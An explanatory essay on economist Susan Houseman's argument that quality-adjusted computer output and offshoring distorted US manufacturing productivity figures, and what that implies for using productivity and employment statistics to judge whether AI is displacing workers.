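# What Susan Houseman's manufacturing research implies for claims about AI job displacement

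## How Houseman found that computers distorted the record of factory productivity

Susan Houseman is an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research. In the 2010s she argued that economists and journalists had misread official productivity statistics and wrongly blamed automation for the collapse of US factory employment after 2000. Other writers have applied her argument about factories to artificial intelligence (AI). It is relevant there because claims that AI is displacing workers often also rest on output per worker and job totals.

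### The puzzle

American manufacturers employed more than 19 million people in 1979. They cut 1.4 million jobs in the 1980s and about 700,000 in the 1990s. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, Houseman (2018) attributes the 1990s loss entirely to outsourcing. Factories took on roughly a million more workers from temp agencies that decade, and statisticians count those workers in the services sector. Job losses accelerated after 2000, with manufacturers cutting 3.4 million jobs, or 20%, by 2007 and another 1.5 million by 2016.

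Measured manufacturing output did not fall when employment did. From 1979 to 2000, inflation-adjusted manufacturing output grew at 97% of the rate of the private sector as a whole, and from 2000 to 2007 it grew slightly faster than the private sector. Because factories appeared to produce as much as ever with a fifth fewer people, many economists concluded that machines had enabled each worker to produce more. They often compared manufacturing to farming, where mechanization displaced most of the workforce while harvests grew. Houseman quotes a typical version of this argument by Binyamin Appelbaum in the *New York Times* in 2016: "Because of automation, there are far fewer jobs in factories."

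The inference from productivity growth to job losses also assumes that demand for the goods responds weakly to lower prices, as demand for food does. When workers produce more per hour, costs and prices tend to fall, customers buy more, and factories may need as many workers as before.

### Why a better computer counts as more output

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per worker or per hour worked. In Houseman's figures, output means value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. A firm that buys $600 of wood and fabric and sells the finished sofa for $1,000 has added $400. To compare years, statisticians adjust for inflation by dividing value added in dollars by a price index called a deflator. If an industry's value added in dollars stays flat while its deflator falls by half, its measured output doubles.

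Computers improve every year, so statisticians adjust their price indexes for quality. The adjustment counts a better product as more output, based on how much more buyers will pay for the improvement. In Houseman's example, buyers will pay 15% more for a new computer with greater speed and memory than last year's model, so 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. If the same 50 people assembled 100 computers in each year, their measured productivity would rise 15% even though automation had not replaced any of their work.

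Houseman thinks the agencies are right to make the adjustment, but she objects to how readers use the result. The proper size of the adjustment is disputed. According to research summarized by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the usual indexes still understate factory productivity.

The effect on the totals was very large. Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon report in *Measuring Manufacturing* (2015) that between 1997 and 2011 the official producer price index fell by 52% a year for microprocessors, 36% for portable computers and 28% for desktop machines. When prices fall 52% a year, a chip maker with flat dollar sales more than doubles its measured output every year. Output in computer and electronic products manufacturing, which includes semiconductors and which Houseman calls "the computer industry", grew 22% a year from 1997 to 2007. Every other manufacturing industry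 grew less than 5% a year, and seven shrank.

An industry's contribution to its sector's growth is roughly its share of the sector's value added times its own growth rate. The computer industry's share of manufacturing value added was between 10% and 13%. With a 12% share, an industry growing 22% a year adds about 2.6 percentage points to manufacturing growth. The published growth rate for manufacturing was 3.6% a year, or 1.2% without the computer industry.

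Over roughly the same years, production of computers and semiconductors moved to Asia. The US share of the world's personal computer production fell from 12% in 2001 to about 5% in 2012, and its share of semiconductor capacity fell from 19% in 2000 to 13% in 2013. Employment in the industry fell faster than in manufacturing as a whole. Yet computer and chip makers had automated their production decades earlier, so Houseman and colleagues attribute most of the productivity growth to research and design, which do not by themselves remove factory jobs. Better products could still reduce employment indirectly, since a buyer who needs a fixed amount of computing could buy fewer, more powerful machines, but that would be a change in demand rather than robots replacing assemblers.

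They also checked how much including the computer industry in the data could mislead researchers. When demand for a state's manufactured goods rises, its factories should hire more workers. They found no such effect in state data that included the computer industry. When they excluded the industry, higher demand raised shipments and employment by roughly equal percentages.

### The Ball State study

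The most widely cited estimate of productivity's part in the job losses came from two Ball State University economists, Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*. Manufacturing lost 5.6 million jobs from 2000 to 2010. They first calculated that producing 2010's output at 2000's productivity would have required more than 20 million workers. Manufacturers actually employed 12.1 million, and they label the difference jobs "not filled due to productivity". They then attributed 87.8% of the actual losses to productivity and 13.4% to trade, with a small offsetting gain from domestic demand.

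Hicks and Devaraj attributed the rise in output per worker mainly to automation and information technology. The press passed this explanation on to the public in stories such as Alabama Public Radio's *Economist Says Manufacturing Job Loss Driven By Technology, Not Globalization* (2016).

Houseman's objection starts with the computer industry figure in the first calculation, which attributes 3.9 million unfilled jobs to productivity, nearly half the total for all manufacturing. The industry had employed only 1.8 million people in 2000 and had lost about 694,000 jobs. She calls the claim "absurd". A computer built in 2010 counts statistically as more than one computer built in 2000, but that does not mean it takes fewer people to build.

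Hicks and Devaraj had themselves warned against reading that table literally. They wrote that consumers would not have bought so much without higher productivity, so the numbers were only an illustration. They also cited Houseman's earlier work on computers and adjusted their second calculation for cheaper imported materials. The computer industry has little effect on the headline figure of 88%. The study's productivity shares, weighted by each industry's job losses, average about 93% with the computer industry and 89% without it.

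Comparing the two calculations reveals a different weakness in the 88%. Furniture makers lost 327,700 jobs. The first calculation attributes about 22,000 unfilled furniture jobs to productivity, equal to 7% of that loss, while the second attributes 81% of the loss to productivity. For fabricated metals, the two figures are 25% and 98%. In every industry, the shares for productivity, trade and demand sum to 100%, which suggests that the productivity share is just the remainder after trade and demand.

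Hicks has not changed his mind. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*, he sent written remarks when Houseman presented her paper in Washington in January 2018, and Larry Mishel, a former president of the Economic Policy Institute, read them aloud. His closest thing to a published reply is a 2024 column for the Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research, *Some More Truth About Manufacturing and Trade*, which does not name her. He wrote that 68 Indiana factory workers in 2021 could make what took 100 in 2000, and that it would be "astonishing" if the statisticians were wrong by 5%. He does not address Houseman's main point, since she accepts quality adjustment as correct but denies that the resulting growth in output per worker shows machines replacing people.

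Hicks has also argued from output. In IB Madison's early 2017 interview *Debunking Trump on trade*, he reasoned that American factories were making more than ever before, "so it surely cannot be trade". The computer industry does matter to this argument. In *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?*, Houseman (2016) found that published figures put manufacturing output 40% higher in 2015 than in 1997. Without the computer industry, output in 2015 was 8% higher than in 1997 and about 5% lower than before the 2008–2009 recession.

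### Houseman's own accounting

Since labor productivity is output divided by labor, employment grows at the rate of output growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If output rises 3% and output per worker rises 2%, employment rises about 1%. This holds for the private sector (p) and for manufacturing (m), so one can subtract the second from the first. With *e* for employment growth, *y* for output growth and *prd* for productivity growth:

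eₚ − eₘ = (yₚ − yₘ) − (prdₚ − prdₘ)

The gap in employment growth equals the gap in output growth minus the gap in productivity growth. When productivity grows faster in manufacturing, the productivity gap is negative, so subtracting it widens the employment gap. This kind of calculation, called a decomposition, splits a change in employment arithmetically into a part matched by output and a part matched by productivity. It does not show what caused either part.

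Houseman ran the decomposition with and without the computer industry. Multiplying each share she reports by the employment gap converts it to percentage points a year.

| Period | Productivity's share of the gap, with computers | Points a year | Productivity's share, without computers | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2016 | 85% | 2.1 | 39% | 1.0 |
| 1979–1989 | 81% | 2.3 | 52% | 1.7 |
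| 1989–2000 | 114% | 2.5 | 19% | 0.4 |
| 2000–2007 | 104% | 3.8 | 75% | 2.7 |
| 2007–2016 | 33% | 0.6 | −2% | 0.0 |

Take the whole period first. From 1977 to 2016 manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 points a year more slowly than private employment. With the computer industry in the data, faster productivity growth accounts for 2.1 of those points and slower output growth for 0.4. Without it the employment gap is almost the same, 2.6 points, because the industry employs a small part of the factory workforce. But the split reverses: productivity now accounts for 1.0 point and output for 1.6. (A share above 100% means that manufacturing output grew faster than private output, so the output term worked in the other direction.)

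Output growth over those 39 years explains the reversal. Measured output rose 19,257% in the computer industry, or more than 14% a year. It rose 45% in the rest of manufacturing, or about 1% a year, and 169% in the private sector without computers, or about 2.6% a year. The difference between the last two rates is the 1.6 points that the decomposition assigns to output.

The 39% figure is uncertain. Houseman cites earlier work by Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth, who found that from 1987 to 2011 productivity outside the computer industry grew at virtually the same rate in manufacturing as in the private sector. On their figures, productivity would account for none of the gap. She attributes part of the difference between their result and the 39% to later revisions of the official data. A large output share also doesn't prove that trade was responsible, since output can lag because customers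 at home want fewer goods, as well as because they buy imports or exports stall. Houseman relies on separate research for trade's role. She concludes only that the decomposition offers no evidence on its face that productivity was entirely or mainly responsible for the decline in factory employment.

### The years of steepest loss

For 2000 to 2007, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with her own table. A fifth of factory jobs disappeared in those years, and even without the computer industry, productivity accounts for about 75% of the gap, or 2.7 points out of 3.6. Output outside the computer industry grew 1.4% a year, the same pace as from 1979 to 2000. So, at least on the official measure, slower output growth in the rest of manufacturing did not cause the job losses. Her figure that manufacturing output without computers grew only 12% as fast as private output in the 2000s covers 2000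 to 2016, and the slump after 2007 lowers it considerably. For 2000 to 2007 alone, the figure is about 60%.

The row also complicates another criticism of the Ball State study. Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, objected that Hicks and Devaraj began their count in 2000. He calculated that without productivity growth, factory employment would have risen 60% between 1987 and 2000, whereas on their method it would have fallen 12% afterwards. Since productivity growth "if anything, fell after 2000", he argued, something else must have changed. He asks a good question about the break, but in Houseman's table, productivity's contribution relative to the rest of the private sector rose after 2000. It rose most with computers excluded, from 0.4 points a year to 2.7.

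Two of Houseman's arguments bear on the row, though she does not discuss it directly. In the first, she reports that between 2000 and 2007 the number of vehicles built in the United States fell nearly 5% a year, while the motor vehicle industry's measured output grew about 3.5% a year. She takes this gap as a sign that quality adjustment had inflated the output figure, and as consistent with manufacturers moving assembly and parts production abroad, mainly to Mexico and Canada.

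If the number of vehicles is the right measure of output for a question about jobs, the industry's output growth is overstated by about 8.5 points a year. By Hicks and Devaraj's job counts, motor vehicle makers employed about 1.3 million people in 2000, roughly 8% of factory workers outside the computer industry. If that share approximates the industry's weight in output, the correction takes about 0.7 of a point off the 2.7. This is probably an overestimate, because a count treats a small car and a heavy pickup as equal, so a shift toward larger vehicles would also make output grow faster than the count. Houseman wrote in 2016 that quality adjustment outside the computer industry, including for cars, has a relatively small effect on the aggregate statistics.

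Houseman also argues that offshoring, the moving of production or tasks abroad, makes manufacturing growth look faster than it is. When a manufacturer replaces a $10 American part with a $6 Chinese one, the price indexes miss the saving because they do not compare the two suppliers' prices. The lower bill for parts then looks like fewer parts, and the factory appears to have added more value itself. In *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*, Houseman, Kurz and colleagues estimate that this overstated the growth of manufacturing value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2007, and that it may account for a fifth to a half of the growth outside the computer industry. A fifth to a half of 1.4% annual growth is 0.3 to 0.7 points, and removing it would lower productivity's share of the gap from 75% to between 55% and 67%.

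If both corrections are at their upper limits and one ignores the overlap between them, productivity's contribution drops to about 1.3 points, a little over a third of the gap. If the corrections are half that size, productivity still accounts for about 55% of the gap. The measurement problems could make Houseman's reading of these years tenable, but only on assumptions that all favor it.

Houseman also replies that, even when the data are accurate, productivity can rise because the least productive work has left the country. She draws on a study by the economist Thomas Holmes of plants that made wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, which takes a lot of labor and is hard to automate. Between 1997 and 2007, imports from Asia closed most of the large plants and halved employment. One large plant that survived made furniture that customers assembled at home. Another imported all its wooden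 furniture from China and had the cutting and sewing for its upholstered furniture done there too. When the labor-intensive plants in an industry like this close, output per worker rises even if the remaining plants install no new machines.

However, closures and offshoring reduce output along with jobs, and manufacturing output outside the computer industry rose by about a tenth between 2000 and 2007. Some factories must have been producing more, at least as statisticians measure output, and Houseman names transportation equipment and chemicals as the industries with especially large gains. The decomposition cannot show how much of that increase came from automation. Houseman writes that automation "may well have contributed" to the job losses in cars and other industries, and that competition from imports may itself have pushed firms to automate.

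## What productivity and job totals can show about AI replacing workers

Writers on AI now draw conclusions from the same statistics that Houseman warned about, but disagree about what they show. In February 2026 Ma, in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported that a Stanford economist saw the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as evidence that AI had started to raise productivity. A month earlier the forecasting firm Oxford Economics had argued that AI could not be replacing many workers, because it found that productivity growth had generally not accelerated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, quotes the firm's reasoning: "If AI were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating."

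Houseman's argument was about factories, but if it is right, productivity growth alone cannot show whether AI is displacing workers. Output per worker also rises when products improve or when companies send low-value work elsewhere, so fast growth may have other causes. AI could also be displacing workers while productivity grows slowly, since a national average can hide large changes in a few occupations.

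### When higher productivity cuts jobs

Even a real gain in productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out the consequences for a single industry. If each of *L* workers produces *A* units, output is *A* × *L*. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, the price is the wage *w* divided by *A*. Employment is then the quantity that customers demand at that price, *D*, divided by output per worker:

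L = D(w/A) / A

If prices fall in line with productivity gains, and wages and incomes stay constant, a 1% rise in productivity changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. When productivity rises 10%, an industry with an elasticity of 0.5 sells about 5% more and needs about 5% fewer workers, while one with an elasticity of 1.5 sells about 15% more and needs about 5% more workers. If companies instead keep prices unchanged and take the savings as profit, sales do not grow and employment falls about 9% whatever the elasticity.

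Employment in American cotton mills rose and then fell. Output per worker grew nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold and the mills hired rapidly. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed just over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Bessen argues that people first buy cloth for the uses they value most. When cloth was expensive, a price cut let many people afford more clothes and eventually curtains. Once they had most of what they wanted, further price cuts did little to increase sales. He finds the same rise and fall in steel and car jobs, though he attributes some of the later losses to trade, especially since the mid-1990s.

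A forecaster who knows only that AI makes programmers 10% more productive cannot tell whether companies will employ more programmers or fewer, because that depends on how much more software people would buy if it were cheaper. Bessen's formula covers technology that helps workers produce more. He sets aside machines that take over a job completely, which he says have been rare. If AI could do all of a programmer's work, extra demand for software would create no extra jobs for programmers. An industry can also keep its total employment steady while replacing some of its workers with people who have different skills.

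### How one industry can dominate the average

Suppose one industry makes 10% of a sector's output and grows 30% in a year, while the other industries do not grow. The sector's output grows 3%, and if employment is flat everywhere, so does output per worker. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that AI was making workers across the sector more productive, although output per worker had risen in only one industry. An average can also hide job losses. If an industry with 2% of the sector's workers cut a quarter of them and produced as much as before, the sector's output per worker would rise only about 0.5%.

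Computers had this effect on manufacturing for decades, as Houseman found and newer research confirms. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) uses total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including machinery and materials as well as labor. Total factor productivity in the computer industry grew 8.3% a year from 1987 to 1997 and 7.4% a year from 1997 to 2009. All other manufacturing industries together contributed almost nothing to manufacturing's productivity growth between 1987 and 2023.

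But Atalay and colleagues also conclude that the official figures understate factory productivity because they miss improvements in products. The government's consumer price measure for televisions fell 15.4% a year from 1997 to 2023. The price index that statisticians use to calculate the output of audio and video equipment makers fell only 1.1% a year. One likely reason is a difference in how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts prices for quality. Its preferred method, which estimates the value of each product feature, is used in 36 of 273 consumer price categories but only three producer price categories.

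If the consumer prices are more accurate, factories produced more than the official figures show. They also used more inputs, because the components they bought had improved too. Atalay and colleagues accounted for both effects using data on what industries buy from one another. They estimate that official statistics understated manufacturing's total factor productivity growth by 0.65 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2023. The understatement was 1.38 points for durable goods, such as cars and electronics, and 0.35 for nondurable goods. Outside manufacturing, the statistics overstated growth by 0.25 points. An earlier version of their paper, from 2025, estimated errors of 1.7 points for durables, 0.4 for nondurables and none outside manufacturing.

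After the correction, manufacturing productivity grew 2.0% a year from 1997 to 2009 and 0.5% from 2009 to 2023, with less of the growth coming from computers. Under other assumptions, the understatement ranges from 0.44 to 0.85 points. The method also infers quality indirectly, from gaps between price indexes, and Atalay and colleagues concede that the consumer indexes may be the ones that are wrong.

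These findings weaken Houseman's argument that slow output growth outside the computer industry accounts for most of the employment gap. Counting more quality improvement raises output and output per worker by the same amount and leaves employment unchanged. Her decomposition would therefore attribute more of the gap to productivity and less to output. The shift would be smaller than the 0.65 points suggest, because the largest error, 5.5 points a year, is in the computer industry, which she had already excluded.

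By these estimates, American factories were more productive than the official figures show, but Houseman's main objection still holds. The extra productivity comes from better televisions and phones, and a sharper television, like a faster computer, does not replace an assembler. The higher productivity is therefore not evidence that automation eliminated more factory jobs.

### Which industries are behind the current figures

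The computer industry now has much less influence on the averages. Atalay and colleagues report that its share of manufacturing output fell from 12.3% in 2000 to 5.5% in 2023, and that its productivity growth slowed to 1.2% a year after 2009. When its share was about 11%, its earlier growth of 7.4% a year added roughly 0.8 percentage points to annual manufacturing productivity growth. At the later share and growth rate, it would add less than 0.1 points.

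The boom in data centers could have restored that influence if American factories made most of the equipment, but companies import most of it, according to economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Furman simulated the boom in a model that the Federal Reserve uses and found that the construction and equipment spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because imports do not add to GDP.

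Recent productivity growth has come mostly from outside manufacturing. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annual rates of 3.6% for all nonfarm business and 0.3% for manufacturing. In June 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that labor productivity had fallen in 14 of 20 manufacturing industries in 2025. Of the six where it rose, only computers and wood products also increased their output. In the other four, productivity rose only because hours fell, which could be due to automation or to the closure of the least productive plants.

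The industries with the fastest productivity growth are not necessarily the ones that use AI most. Retail trade and agriculture led total factor productivity gains in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). Baily, Byrne and colleagues found from company surveys that AI use is particularly high in the information sector, which includes software (*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, 2026).

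AI developers could distort the averages as computer makers did. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. If these companies sell much more without hiring in proportion, output per worker in software will rise even if none of their customers replaces any workers. Quality adjustment could enlarge the effect if statisticians count each improved model as more output.

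Spending on AI can also raise productivity before anyone uses it. Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity benefit from using AI. In it, the data-center boom and the accompanying rise in share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If the labor force and working hours did not change, employment rose by about 0.3%, so output per worker also rose by roughly 0.3%.

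### Workers missing from the count

Job totals have a similar weakness because they count workers by employer, not by workplace. Factory employment fell 4% from 1989 to 2000, but Houseman reports that it would have risen an estimated 1.3% if statisticians had counted temporary agency workers where they worked. *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2012) estimates that agency staff added 2.3% to the manufacturing workforce in 1989 and 9.2% in 2006.

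Leaving out agency workers also distorts measured productivity. When a measure includes all of a factory's output but only the workers on its payroll, the rise in agency workers from 2.3% to 9.2% adds nearly 0.4 percentage points a year to measured growth in output per worker. The direction of the error changes with the business cycle. Factories let agency workers go in a recession, so the labor they use falls by more than the official count shows. In the recovery they bring agency workers back, and the extra output is credited to the permanent staff. *Manufacturers’ Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2017) found that official figures understated productivity growth in the 2008–2009 recession, overstated it in the recovery and overstated it on net from 2007 to 2015.

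Today's data may have a gap of this kind. Statisticians correct their job estimates against state unemployment insurance records, which list workers by name and Social Security number. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes that many companies include unauthorized immigrants in the headcount they report to the BLS but leave them off the insurance records. If the correction removes these workers from the job count while GDP still includes what they produce, output per worker will look too high.

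Offshoring bias also makes productivity look too high, because price indexes don't record the saving when a factory switches to a cheaper foreign supplier. The size of the error depends on how much buying moves abroad and how large the discount is. Houseman and colleagues found that the imported share of the materials factories use rose from under 17% in 1997 to 25% in 2007, and that parts from countries such as China typically cost 30% to 50% less. A shift of 8 percentage points at a 40% discount means the index overstated the price of materials by about 3% by 2007. They estimate that offshoring inflated manufacturing's total factor productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. This overstatement is much smaller than the understatement Atalay and colleagues found, so if both estimates are right, the official figures for manufacturing are still too low on balance.

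Office work can move in the same way. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 employees and value added of $150 million, or $150,000 per employee. It closes its claims department of 200 people and pays an American contractor $12 million a year to do the work. Its value added falls to $138 million, but value added per employee rises 15%, to $172,500, because it now has only 800 employees. The claims workers now count as business services employees, so employment in insurance falls while national employment does not.

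Suppose the insurer then switches to a foreign contractor that charges $6 million. American employment falls too. If the price indexes don't capture the lower price, the insurer appears to buy half as much claims work and to add another $6 million of value itself. Neither change involved AI, but the insurance industry's figures would show fewer workers and higher output per worker, as they would if AI had taken over the claims work. Houseman and colleagues estimated offshoring bias only for the materials that factories buy, so their estimates can't be used to tell how large the error is for office services.

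### How much displacement the Oxford Economics test could detect

The latest official figures show no acceleration in productivity growth. Output per hour in nonfarm business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% rate for that quarter is one quarter's growth of about 0.9%, annualized. In private nonfarm business, annual productivity growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, rather than doubling, according to the Bureau.

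The Productivity Institute puts the current trend in productivity growth at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2.0% between 2009 and 2019. Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman believes AI is beginning to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Oxford Economics could therefore repeat its argument today, but the test can detect only very large changes. American employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls. If AI replaced a million of them in a year without changing total output, and none found other work, output per worker would rise about 0.6%. If they all found new jobs in which they produced half as much as the average worker, it would rise about 0.3%. Productivity growth changed by 0.8 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, so ordinary variation could hide either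 effect.

The test is weaker still because gains from new technologies often take years to appear, as Oxford Economics acknowledges. Companies that adopt a technology first spend staff time writing software and reorganizing work. Statisticians count those hours but miss much of what staff produce in them, so measured productivity is too low during the investment boom and recovers later, a pattern economists call the J-curve. In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) estimate that standard figures may understate US total factor productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year for this reason.

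The test is much stronger against claims of mass replacement. If AI had replaced 8 million workers (5% of the total) in a year without reducing output, and those workers had not taken other jobs, output per worker would have risen by more than 5% on top of its usual growth. Even if the statistics understated growth by 1.6 points, they would still show most of that increase.

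## Separating AI from other causes of job loss

When output per worker rises while jobs disappear, people can easily blame machines and overlook government decisions. Houseman argues that widespread denial of globalization's role in the factory losses held back an informed debate over trade policy. Losses blamed on automation look inevitable, while losses blamed on imports lead voters to ask why Washington opened the market on the terms it did. Similarly, a company that blames AI for its layoffs draws attention away from interest rates and tariffs, which are also policy choices.

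Economists look for the causes of job loss by comparing industries or places that were heavily exposed to a possible cause with others that were barely exposed. Houseman relies on such studies to argue that trade contributed to the loss of manufacturing jobs.

### Imports, tariffs and the dollar

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets called commuting zones. They estimated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from the industries it specialized in, so a furniture town counted as more exposed than a meatpacking town. Imports also grow when Americans buy more, and that extra demand can create jobs at home. To isolate changes inside China, they predicted each zone's exposure from China's sales to other rich countries.

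An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. From 2000 to 2007, these imports grew by $1,839 per worker, which implies a fall of 1.1 points, or 55% of the actual fall. But Autor and colleagues calculated that changes in China drove only about half of the variation in import growth, so they counted only about half of the effect. Chinese competition then explains 26% of the decline from 2000 to 2007 and 21% (about 1.5 million jobs) of the decline from 1990 to 2007. Houseman rounds this to a quarter.

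Comparing zones shows how much more exposed zones lost than others. To get a national total, Autor and colleagues had to assume that the lost jobs did not reappear in less exposed zones. The American Enterprise Institute's critique, *You Autor Know*, reports that the effect tends to shrink by more than half when later studies correct problems in the analysis. Halving the 21% would leave about a tenth of the decline.

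Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, studied Congress's October 2000 vote to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Since 1980 those low tariffs had depended on a waiver that had to be renewed every year. Without renewal, the average tariff would have risen from 4% to 37%. The vote did not change the tariffs that importers paid, so a chart of tariff rates would not show its effect, but companies could now move production to China without risking a sudden tariff increase.

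The threatened tariff increase varied by industry, mostly because of rates that Congress had set in 1930. Employment fell about 8% further in an industry at the 75th percentile of that increase than in one at the 25th. Pierce and Schott found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China equivalent terms in 1980. The Richmond Fed notes that their method does not show exactly what share of total job losses the policy change caused.

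The strong dollar was a third influence. Campbell (2017) reports in *Relative Prices, Hysteresis, and the Decline of American Manufacturing* that American labor costs per unit of output rose 33% relative to those of trading partners between 1995 and 2001. Industries that traded more lost more jobs, and the jobs did not return when the dollar fell. Canadian factory employment grew from 1998 to 2003 while American factory employment fell sharply, and it declined only after Canada's currency rose. Campbell estimates that the rise in relative costs led to the loss of about 1.5 million American jobs between 1995 and 2005, though he calls the estimate rough. Adding this figure to the 1.5 million jobs lost to Chinese competition could count some losses twice, because a strong dollar also makes Chinese goods cheaper.

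### Computers, robots and machine tools

Houseman found much weaker evidence that automation caused the job losses. She relies partly on *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014), which ranked manufacturing industries by the share of their investment that went into computers. Across all manufacturing from 1980 to 2009, output per worker grew much faster in the industries where that share was highest. Without the industries that make computers, the advantage was only a few percentage points in the late 1990s and had vanished by 2009.

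A second measure showed a larger effect from automation. Industries that used more of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machines, raised output per worker faster in the 1980s and 1990s. But their lead stopped growing after 1999, just before factory employment collapsed.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Robots and Jobs* that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. They could distinguish this effect from that of Chinese and Mexican imports. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. Even if all of them had been factory jobs, they would equal only about 8% of the nearly 5 million that manufacturers cut between 2000 and 2016. Houseman accepts the finding but argues that companies had installed too few robots to explain much of the collapse.

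Evidence published after Houseman's review suggests that automation played a larger role over a longer period. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) studied lathes, drills and other metalworking tools that are controlled by a program instead of by hand. They recorded which tools each industry used in 1958, then used foreign manufacturers' exports to track how quickly each type became computerized. Using foreign exports reduces the risk of mistaking an American industry's own troubles for the effect of the tools. The results hold after accounting for import competition.

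McEwen (2025), in *When computers took over the factory floor*, reports that computerized tools raised labor productivity by 7% and cut production employment by 12% from 1970 to 2010. Local employment did not fall overall, because people found work in other kinds of manufacturing and in wholesale and retail. These findings make it hard to argue that automation eliminated few factory jobs. They do less to explain the sudden losses after 2000, since computerized tools already made up as much as 40% of the tools, by value, in the most exposed industries by 1990.

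### Imports that raise productivity

The studies of trade and automation treat the two as separate causes, but imports can themselves raise output per worker, as Houseman argues they did in the furniture industry. *The Case of the Disappearing Large-Employer Manufacturing Plants* (Holmes 2011) reports that the import share of wooden bedroom and dining room furniture rose from 29.5% in 1997 to 61.8% in 2007. Twelve American plants in this industry had at least 1,000 workers in 1997. Seven of them were in the Southeast, where the work relied on many low-paid employees. By 2007, none of those seven was still a large producer of wooden furniture.

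A plant in Ohio and another in Wisconsin together employed about a tenth of the industry's remaining workers. Holmes found that both had many white-collar staff. The Ohio plant had advertised for a "social media specialist".

Suppose an industry has one plant where 800 people produce $40 million of furniture and another where 200 people produce $20 million. Output per worker averages $60,000. If imports close the first plant, the average rises by two-thirds, to $100,000, even though nothing has changed at the second plant.

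Imports can also push companies to automate. Pierce and Schott found that plants that survived the change in China's trade status began using more capital relative to labor. Some may have bought labor-saving machines, and others may have switched to products that need fewer workers. If a plant installs a machine because Chinese competition has lowered the prices it can charge, both trade and automation contribute to the resulting job losses, and no calculation can neatly divide those losses between them.

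### A test based on output

Changes in output may help distinguish job losses caused by automation from those caused by imports. Automation should lower costs and let an industry sell more with fewer workers, whereas imports take away its customers, so output and employment fall together. Holmes reports that a steel plant in Gary, Indiana, employed 30,000 people in 1950 and about 5,000 six decades later, while its capacity grew from 6 million to 7.5 million tons a year. The furniture industry, by contrast, cut both jobs and production.

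Acemoglu and colleagues applied this reasoning to the industries that invested most in computers. Output in these industries declined relative to other industries in the 1990s and 2000s, and where output per worker rose faster, it was because employment fell even faster than output. Weak demand could explain why output grew little, but not why it fell. Houseman reads the pattern as a sign of import competition. Acemoglu and colleagues do not go that far, and write that their results "defy a simple explanation".

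The timing only partly supports her. Output in these industries fell behind fastest in the 2000s, when Chinese imports surged. But employment fell behind mostly in the 1990s and then stabilized relative to other industries, even though import competition should have widened the gap.

The test for AI would start with industries whose tasks AI can do. If AI were replacing programmers, software should become cheaper and companies should produce more of it with fewer people. The table shows how several causes of job loss would affect an industry, with output measured by sales volume.

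| Cause | Output | Jobs | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lowers costs and prices | Rises | Fall if demand responds weakly to prices | Rises |
| Imports take customers | Falls | Fall | Often rises, as labor-intensive firms close |
| High interest rates reduce spending | Falls | Fall | Rises or falls |
| Companies shed surplus staff | About the same | Fall | Rises |
| Companies move tasks abroad | About the same | Fall | Rises |

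The test works best for ruling out falling demand as the only cause. If an industry's output rises while its employment falls, high interest rates alone can't explain the lost jobs. But companies that hired too many people during the pandemic could later dismiss them without producing less, and their figures would look much like those of companies that had automated. Offshoring produces similar figures when companies sell as much as before with fewer American employees.

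The test can also miss real displacement. Suppose AI makes an industry's workers 10% more productive and lower prices raise sales by 5%, but high interest rates cut demand by 8%. Output falls about 3% and employment about 12%. The drop in demand alone would have cut employment by 8%, so AI accounts for about a third of the loss. Someone who looked only at falling output would blame interest rates for all of it. Comparing the industry with others that faced the same interest rates but used AI less would help separate the two effects.

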